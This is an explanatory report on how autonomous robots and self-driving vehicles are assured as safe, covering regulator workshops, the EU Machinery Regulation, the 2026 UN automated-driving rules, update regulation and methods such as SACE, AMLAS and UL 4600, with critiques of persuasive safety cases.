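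An assessor can learn little from the 93% figure about the drivers who matter most, those who are dangerously slow to take over. If 2 drivers in 100 were that slow, a program that never predicted a slow takeover would classify 98 of the 100 correctly, but would give neither slow driver the extra time they needed. An assessor would want to know what share of slow drivers the network identifies, and whether it does as well with people whose data was not used to train it. Twenty people are too few to include many of the slowest drivers. Questionnaires about stress or workload would also be awkward to use on a daily commute.

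The team also looked for ways to allow for the network's errors in the design of the car. Radu Calinescu and colleagues later published one such method. Engineers check each prediction, for instance by testing whether small changes to the input would alter it. They then count errors separately for predictions that pass the check and those that fail. If the network is right on 98% of the predictions that pass but only 70% of those that fail (illustrative figures), the car can respond to a failed check with a stronger alert. Software searches for a set of responses that meets the safety requirement in a probabilistic model of the car and driver.

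Calinescu and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The method makes good use of an imperfect network, but its guarantee applies to the model and holds only while the error rates stay the same. Those rates may change as drivers get used to the alerts.

### The review of 22 projects

Preston and colleagues looked at 22 of the programme's projects to find out how well the teams had considered people and their work. Seven were in health and social care, four in road vehicles and three at sea, and the rest were in fields ranging from satellites to quarrying. They concluded that only the ASSIST team had applied a method for understanding the wider work system.

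Several teams did parts of this. Many consulted experts or future users, which was one of the most common human-centred steps. Teams on three projects, covering road vehicles, quarry machines and factory robots, used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards. In this method, engineers take each command in a system and ask what would happen if it came too early, too late, wrongly or not at all. For the hospital robot, they might ask what happens if a porter tells it to continue while a second porter is still moving the bed. A list of component faults would miss this hazard because no part has failed.

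The SafeSCAD team called its framework human-centred and involved users in the evaluation. In their review, Preston and colleagues disagree with the label because the team concentrated on the driver and the algorithm rather than the system around them. They also think a team building fruit-picking robots may have missed hazards by not considering the whole farm.

The "only ASSIST" finding warrants caution. All three reviewers worked at the University of York, which ran the programme. Two of them, Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli, were also on the ASSIST team (see its study protocol, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*), so they judged their own project to be the only one that met the standard. The reviewers were also planning a framework for human-centred assurance, and the gap they found is an argument for it.

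The standard for counting a project is open to dispute. Preston and colleagues describe a hospital medication project as focused "on the clinical system rather than the technology itself", yet don't count it. They also don't count the road-vehicle project, TIGARS, whose team used a method that examines how ordinary variations in work combine to cause trouble. A different reviewer might have counted one or both. Preston and colleagues give no scoring rules and don't say whether the reviewers made their judgements independently.

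The general conclusion would hold even if the true number were three or four out of 22, because most teams would still have studied the machine more closely than the workplace. But the review came after the projects had ended, so the reviewers could only suggest where a wider study might have helped. To show that it would have helped, somebody would have to carry one out, for example on the fruit-picking robots, and find a serious hazard that the original team missed.

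### What British regulators asked for in 2024

On 2 September 2024, a research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum held a workshop on inspection robots. Six regulatory and assurance bodies sent speakers: the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

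Speakers raised concerns about all five barriers: new or changed functions, incomplete descriptions of operating conditions, robots repurposed for tasks beyond their original safety limits, decisions that users cannot understand, and operators with reduced situation awareness. They also described practical obstacles, including off-the-shelf parts of uncertain quality, a lack of agreed benchmarks, and doubt about who is liable when a robot fails.

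They wanted developers to start the safety case early in the design, compare several designs, and state every assumption about the machine and its surroundings. The case should cover normal operation, fallback modes, and foreseeable misuse by operators. Tests should show that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. The Safe-ROS prototype would not yet meet that last demand, because its safety program shares a computer and a scanner with the navigation software.

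Abeywickrama and colleagues report two requests that are in tension: developers should guarantee that a person can intervene when needed, and safety mechanisms should allow for the absence of human oversight. A design can satisfy both if a person can stop the robot and the robot also reaches a safe state by itself when nobody responds.

After the talks, mixed groups of participants discussed four kinds of robot and raised different concerns about each.

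| Robot | Concerns particular to it |
|---|---|
| Railway inspection vehicle | Straying onto working track, trespassers, theft |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Missed inspections caused by mapping errors, software faults that hardware must make up for, battery disposal |
| Underwater robot | Unpredictable surroundings, differences between inshore and offshore work, responsibility for failures |
| Firefighting drone | Unsafe decisions in uncertain conditions, cyberattacks |

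These are differences between machines more than disagreements between regulators. The organisers grouped the speakers' answers by theme to keep each body anonymous, which probably helped them speak frankly. As a result, the published account doesn't show whether the aviation and nuclear regulators, for example, would accept different evidence for the same claim.

The account lists kinds of evidence but no amounts. It says only that evidence should be in proportion to the complexity of the robot's function, so a developer has to guess whether 3,000 test runs would be enough or 30,000. No regulator committed to approving a robot that had the listed evidence.

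### The nuclear workshop of 2019

An earlier workshop shows how a lack of agreement can stop developers before a regulator has refused anything. On 12 April 2019, nuclear operators, robot makers and academics met six people from the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Manchester. Luckcuck's *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* reports a perception that operators did not want autonomy and that the regulator would not readily permit it. This stand-off seemed to have stalled even partly autonomous systems until shortly before the meeting.

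The participants worked from four real cases: remote-controlled arms inside a fusion reactor, two laser cutters for radioactive material, and a robot arm in a sealed box. The machines relied on physical protection. One laser could fire only when it pointed at a reinforced plate, and a "fuse curtain" cut the power to the other if its beam left the safe area. Most operators made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail.

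That assumption is prudent for a laser cutter behind a wall, because simple hardware can prevent the worst outcome. It works less well when the danger lies in what the robot chooses to do, because a curtain can't detect that a robot has selected the wrong drum to cut. Physical protection can also be out of date, since engineers designed existing containment with human strength in mind and a robot arm may be much stronger. When a robot breaks down inside, people may have to enter the hazardous area it was meant to keep them out of.

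The participants also identified an adaptation problem. Heat and other forces can warp the inside of a fusion reactor, so a robot that plans its movements from an old map might hit a wall. Such a change in the surroundings invalidates earlier tests just as a change in the software would.

In 2024 the nuclear group in Manchester still wanted hardware to compensate for software errors, and wanted developers to limit safety claims to the autonomous parts of a system. Attitudes may have softened a little, since participants were now discussing what such claims should contain, but two meetings with different participants are weak evidence of a trend.

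### A roadmap of more than 20 years

Thirty people met for five days in June 2024 at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands to discuss how to make autonomous systems reliable. The participants listed in the workshop's report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), came almost entirely from universities and research institutes, and none came from a regulator. The report gives the researchers' view of what regulators will need.

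They based the discussion on 11 cases. In one, engineers had checked a robot arm for catching space debris against 20 requirements. Monitors detected the faults the engineers injected, but the limits of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. In another, from the York programme, a drone inspecting a mine had to retrace its path and land safely if it lost its signal. Satellite positioning does not work underground, and in the worst case a damaged drone could start a fire or an explosion. The team tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulator and then did further work in Boulby Mine in Yorkshire, but the workshop still lists getting stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions as an open problem.

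According to the workshop's report, certification is perhaps the most prominent obstacle, because existing standards don't suit machines that adapt, learn and work in open surroundings. Another unsolved problem is how to combine different kinds of evidence. For example, there is no agreed way to turn a proof about the decision software, simulations of the sensors and a few physical trials of the whole robot into one level of confidence. For a robot that hands a table leg to a person, researchers used the results of each method to correct the others. A physical experiment can reveal, for instance, that a model assumed the wrong hand position. This improves each piece of evidence but doesn't provide a way to measure how much confidence they justify together.

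One group scored the cases from 0 to 5 on characteristics such as risk, regulation and how quickly a person would have to take over. All the cases scored 4 or 5 for risk, but their regulation scores ranged from 1 to 5. Although the group calls these scores subjective, they illustrate that how strictly machines are regulated may not closely match their risk, so a developer can face very different demands for machines of similar risk.

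The participants expected templates for evidence within 10 years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in 10 to 20 years, and broad regulatory acceptance in more than 20. These dates came from a group exercise, not a forecasting method. Robotaxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so regulators do permit particular machines before there is broad acceptance. The Manchester team is already working on reusable patterns.

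The three workshops reached many of the same conclusions, but not independently. Michael Fisher helped to organise the 2019 and September 2024 meetings and attended the one at the Lorentz Center. Matt Luckcuck helped to organise the 2019 and Lorentz Center meetings. In 2019 both worked in the University of Liverpool's Autonomy and Verification Lab, and all three reports call for better ways of verifying autonomous systems. Agreement among regulators who had met separately, with organisers from another field, would be stronger evidence.

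Developers would also learn more from a mock approval than from another general discussion. Researchers could write a complete assurance case for the hospital robot, plant several errors in it, and send it to different regulators to assess separately. One error might be a claim that the factory's detection tests still apply after the detector has been retrained. The regulators would record which errors they found, whether they would approve the robot, and what further evidence would change their decision. This would reveal differences between sectors without exposing patients to the robot.

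## What laws and standards require as evidence

The British regulators who met in 2024 listed the kinds of evidence they wanted but did not say how much. A supplier that sells the hospital robot in the European Union after 20 January 2027 must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before it goes on sale or into service. The regulation exempts cars, aircraft and seagoing ships, which have their own rules. It also exempts machines for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

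### The Machinery Regulation and the five barriers

The regulation's detailed requirements are in Annex III, where point 1.2.1, on control systems, covers adaptation and limits on behaviour. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

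Tests alone could hardly show that nothing the robot learns will ever be hazardous. A Simplex design makes this claim much easier to support, because engineers mainly have to show that learning cannot alter the backup controller or the decision module. The movement space could be a map of permitted corridors. The task is easy to define for a robot that carries linen, but much harder for a general-purpose robot.

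The same point requires the robot to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions installed on it, for five years after each installation. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for a year. At one shift a day, a year of the numerical data in the earlier storage example would take up about 440 gigabytes, which is affordable. However, the regulation doesn't specify how detailed the record must be. A supplier might argue that "obstacle detected" is enough, although nobody could tell from that entry why the robot braked late. The records also serve only to demonstrate compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for its request, so a hospital that wants to investigate its own near misses should secure access in its contract.

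Point 1.1.6 requires such a machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to operators in a comprehensible way. This is an ergonomics requirement, so it concerns the stress and discomfort of people who work with the machine. Operators include a porter but not a patient in the corridor. The point does not require a test of whether the stated reason caused the action.

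Under point 3.2.4, autonomous mobile machines have a remote supervisor, who may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must alert the supervisor to present or impending danger, and it must not operate when the supervisory function is off. The permitted actions do not include answering a robot's questions, as Waymo's assistants do for its cars, though a supplier might argue that telling a waiting robot to proceed is the same as starting it. The point sets no response time or maximum number of robots per supervisor. A hospital with one supervisor for 200 robots could therefore comply on an ordinary day and still have a dangerous queue of calls during a fire alarm.

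For cross-domain use, the regulation relies on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which must cover the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The factory assessment would not cover patients with walking frames, so the supplier would need a new one for the hospital.

### Two readings of "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", although the term helps determine which products need assessment by an outside body. Annex I lists machines and safety components that need special assessment. Part A includes safety components and systems built into machines if they perform safety functions and have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. According to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), products in Part A always need assessment by an outside body. For products in Part B,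 the manufacturer can do its own assessment if it follows a harmonised standard that covers the requirements.

On the narrow reading, only a machine that keeps learning in service is self-evolving. This is the more natural meaning, and it explains why Annex III mentions a learning phase. The hospital robot's supplier could then avoid Part A by freezing the detector after training.

On the broad reading, any trained model counts, because its behaviour evolved from data instead of being written by a programmer. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support this reading by mentioning opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both. They also exclude software that is incapable of learning and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it to recognise a walking frame, so both sides can cite the exclusion.

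The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a detector that has stopped learning can miss a patient on crutches as easily as one that is still learning, and an outside assessor might find the weakness. The European Union also lets the Commission place a high-risk category in Part A when no harmonised standard covers it or when methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Under that rule uncertainty leads to more scrutiny, whereas York's 2018 paper warned of cases where regulators approved machines because they had no agreed way to assess them.

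### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act would have applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to some of the same machines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that came into force on 27 July 2026, was passed to remove this overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission will now add the technical requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it makes under powers the legislators have given it.

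The new requirements must apply from 2 August 2028. According to the Department for the Economy, they must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The provisions on incident reporting and training data would help the hospital most. At present, Annex III does not require a supplier to show that its training pictures included people with walking frames.

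These requirements will apply only if the AI performs a safety function and the product is one that Annex I lists for outside assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore also affects the new rules. If a frozen detector built into the robot is not self-evolving, the robot may fall outside both Part A and the requirements for high-risk AI. A detector that the supplier sells separately as a safety component is harder to exempt, because Part B lists devices that detect people. The British government expects few machines to meet the conditions for now.

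For about eighteen months, suppliers will work with the current Annex III. During that time they can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, because there are no standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. EUROGIP notes that the effect of the reform depends on what the delegated act contains.

### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves, in two versions with closely matching technical content. The first is a global technical regulation. Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for writing such a regulation into national law, but can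 decline to do so if it gives reasons. The second, UN Regulation 185, will let countries recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

The rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, and to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must then present a safety case and monitor the vehicles after approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the management system must be audited and that each vehicle must store safety data.

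The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, and accepted that their methods may differ. One method is to simulate a reference driver and require the car to avoid every crash that this driver would avoid. The result depends on the driver's assumed reaction time. At 50 kilometres an hour, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in about 24 metres, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35. A car that stops in 30 metres would be better than the slower driver but worse than the faster one. Another method is to list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down beside a parked bus, and check that the car does the same.

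Guidance on the rules is also flexible about the amount of evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that test participants should resemble the expected users and not all be engineers, and that manufacturers should be encouraged to justify the number of participants with a calculation. For tests of how the car responds when it can no longer continue, however, the Commission removed references to user numbers and statistical methods. Flexibility is reasonable for vehicles as different as a motorway car and a slow campus shuttle, but it could lead two national authorities to demand very different amounts of evidence for the same car.

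Some requirements may have no test. In a paper for the working group, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 without a specific assessment, and assessments without a corresponding requirement (GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper for an October 2026 meeting). Under mutual recognition, a country that accepts another's approval also accepts how the other country's assessors filled those gaps.

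The manufacturer states the operational design domain, and assessors can test the car inside it, at its boundary or outside it. A car that cannot continue must reach a mitigated risk condition, the rules' equivalent of a minimal risk condition. SAE's proposed explanation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), is that any car that leaves its design domain must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules. The regulation also bars unreasonable disruption to traffic, which could apply to blocked junctions like those in the San Francisco power cut. But Britain has listed the definition of a mitigated risk condition and the car's duties after it stops among the open questions.

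Manufacturers must report on their vehicles in service, and the European Commission has tested leading indicators that they might use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Commission researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). As with monitors for unfamiliar input, most alarms could still be false, and the measure cannot cover anything the car has failed to detect.

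Work on reuse and explanation has barely begun. British officials have considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier need not repeat every assessment for each new vehicle model. They warn that the requirements are hard to divide between the system and the vehicle, that a supplier may withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Japan has proposed a review of systems in which one AI model does all the driving, because investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

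### Ten seconds to take over

The older UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars that keep to their lane. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a request and makes it more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop by itself, unless it has a severe fault. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

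The car must start the request early enough to stop before any event it can foresee, such as the end of its approved stretch of road. At 60 kilometres an hour, the original speed limit for these systems, the car travels about 201 metres during the 10 seconds and the braking. The UN later raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour without changing the 10 seconds, and at that speed the car needs about 524 metres. A map can show the end of the approved stretch that far ahead, but the car's sensors may not detect a stopped lorry at that distance. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or steer by itself in response to sudden hazards.

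Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover in experiments, but only half of York's estimate for regaining situation awareness, and the slowest drivers can take more than ten seconds just to act. The 2026 rules depend more on checking whether the driver is ready. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company, explains that a car with a fallback user has to verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person doesn't respond, the car has to reach a mitigated risk condition.

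According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council propose a stricter check, under which the driver should be in a position to use the controls and should already have responded appropriately to the transfer. They would also let the driver's gaze be on any of several relevant areas, such as the mirrors or the windscreen, instead of just one. The experiments support requiring a demonstrated response, since drivers often have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic. The group also wants the car to reduce its control gradually and take over again if the driver steers dangerously. Like other forms of shared control, this is easier to justify at a planned handover than when the car's sensors are failing.

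### Three ways to regulate updates

Regulators have found different answers to the problem that an update makes earlier evidence out of date.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes when it approves a medical device. Congress gave it this power in 2022. Under the agency's guidance on AI software, the plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and release the update. The manufacturer can make changes that follow the plan without a new application, though other changes may need one.

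The hospital robot is not a medical device, but a similar plan would suit its detector. The supplier could commit to retraining only on corridor pictures and to releasing a version only if it passes a test with 30,000 people, including enough with crutches and walking frames. Setting the pass mark in advance prevents the supplier from lowering it after a disappointing result, but not from making repeated attempts. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, a supplier that tries ten has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

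The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes "learned" systems, which have finished learning, from "learning" systems, which still learn. It starts with learned systems because they can be assessed as fixed designs. Similarly, 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that engineers train before use and then freeze. In late 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications that build on this guidance. Engineers test the frozen model on new data, then check that the version running on the aircraft's computer behaves in the same way. Each retrained version must be approved as a design change. This keeps the evidence applicable to the system in use, but it slows updates, so a fault that engineers could fix in a week may stay in service for much longer.

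The EU Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either added guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

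Retraining the detector would often not count as a substantial modification under this definition. Updates the supplier planned are excluded, although a supplier with a certificate from an outside body must report changes that may affect compliance. Even an unplanned update that makes the detector miss walking frames might not count if the remedy is more training data rather than a new guard. The definition suits physical changes, such as fitting a stronger motor to a press, better than it suits changes to software.

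| Approach | Planned retraining of the detector | Learning on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-agreed plan, as for medical devices | No new application if the update passes the agreed tests | Possible if the plan covers it |
| Aviation | Approval as a design change | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance |
| Machinery Regulation | Usually not a substantial modification | Allowed if no learned change could be hazardous |

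The pre-agreed plan seems the best fit for the hospital because it allows quick updates and specifies the evidence for each one. But regulators have to judge the tests before anyone has seen the faults that future versions will have. The UN group on automated driving has left thresholds for updates to a later phase. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Netherlands has suggested auditing how a manufacturer manages its AI, so that model updates would not need re-approval. An audit can show that a company tests its updates, but a company with good procedures could still miss a fault like Waymo's school-bus fault, which came from a combination of new and old code.

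### How SACE, AMLAS and UL 4600 work

Laws state what a manufacturer must show but leave much of the method open. The University of York developed SACE to guide engineers through the safety case for a whole autonomous system. Its eight stages would go roughly as follows for the hospital robot.

1. Describe the operating context, including the corridors, the people in them and what the robot decides for itself.
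2. Find hazardous scenarios by combining the robot's decisions with situations, such as a turn at a corner where a patient is approaching on crutches.
3. Define a safe operating concept, for example slowing down before a wet floor.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for the sensors, software and brakes.
5. Show that the design can meet those requirements.
6. Look for hazardous failures that the design itself could cause, such as a scanner that bright sunlight blinds.
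7. Show what happens when the robot leaves its stated context, for instance when a fire alarm closes the doors.
8. Verify by test, simulation or proof that the robot meets the requirements.

SACE treats operation outside the stated context as a separate stage. This is useful because a robot can work perfectly within its design domain and still fail to detect that it has left that domain.

York's other method, AMLAS, covers the parts of a system that use machine learning, such as the detector. Engineers first take a safety requirement from the wider system, for example that the robot must detect a person in time to stop. They express it in measurable terms, such as missing no more than one person in 10,000 in any normal lighting. Next, they specify the data and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They train the model and record why they chose it over the alternatives.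 A separate team tests it on data that the developers have not used. Finally, they install the model in the robot and check that it still meets the requirement with the robot's own camera and computer. If a stage fails, the engineers go back to an earlier one.

Each of AMLAS's six stages produces evidence and a piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation, so after retraining, engineers can see which pieces to replace, beginning with the data. AMLAS deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it is much less useful for a robot that learns on the ward.

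UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, particularly vehicles without a human driver. UL, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. The manufacturer sets out its safety case, then works through long lists of prompts about hazards, sensors, maintenance, human behaviour and common mistakes. It must address each prompt or, where the standard allows, justify leaving it out. An assessor independent of the development team checks the case. The manufacturer also chooses indicators that would show a claim is false and monitors them in service, as in a dynamic assurance case.

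The prompts make it harder to overlook a known problem, such as a pedestrian who crosses the road away from a crossing, but they can't include problems nobody has encountered. Neither York's methods nor UL 4600 sets an acceptable accident rate or a number of tests, so two competent teams could follow the same method and gather very different amounts of evidence.

### Uncertainty that the methods leave

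*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why assurance arguments for AI-based autonomous systems remain weaker than those for conventional systems. It recommends causal models of the machine and its surroundings, which would let engineers argue more rigorously that their requirements are complete and consistent.

In the hospital, for example, low sun through a west window might make the detector miss people, and visitors might mostly come in the afternoon. A causal model would connect the time of day to both the glare and the number of visitors. If engineers had tested the detector in the afternoon when the ward was quiet, and in crowded corridors in the morning, they would see from the model that they had missed the dangerous combination of glare and crowds. The model could also leave something out, such as a newly polished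 floor that reflects the sun.

Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain because the systems and their surroundings are so complex. They call for reflective, iterative assurance, in which engineers keep re-examining their argument and state how strong each claim is. This is sensible, but a regulator who learns that a claim is moderately well supported must still judge whether that is enough to approve the system for a hospital ward.

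### Cases written to persuade

The company that writes an assurance case usually wants approval, and critics worry that the format encourages it to collect evidence for a conclusion it has already reached. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined the work. Many of the hazards were still unresolved when the contractor handed the case over.

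Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe. For the hospital robot, that would mean spending a week looking for a combination of window, coat and angle that makes it miss a person on crutches, rather than reporting that it detects them in 99.99% of tests.

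Defenders of assurance cases reply that bias affects other methods too. A manufacturer can design a product to pass a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An assurance case at least shows the reasoning, so reviewers can challenge it. The current version of Goal Structuring Notation lets them add challenges to the diagram next to the claims they dispute. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, requires engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one.

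These replies have merit, but they depend on reviewers having enough time, independence and access to data. A supplier that pays its own reviewer may get a gentler review, and a hospital seldom has the expertise to do the review itself. Haddon-Cave kept the idea of a safety case but wanted shorter documents that the people responsible for the aircraft could understand. Leveson also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Such evidence is hard to get because industries that adopt safety cases often change their inspections, training and management at the same time.
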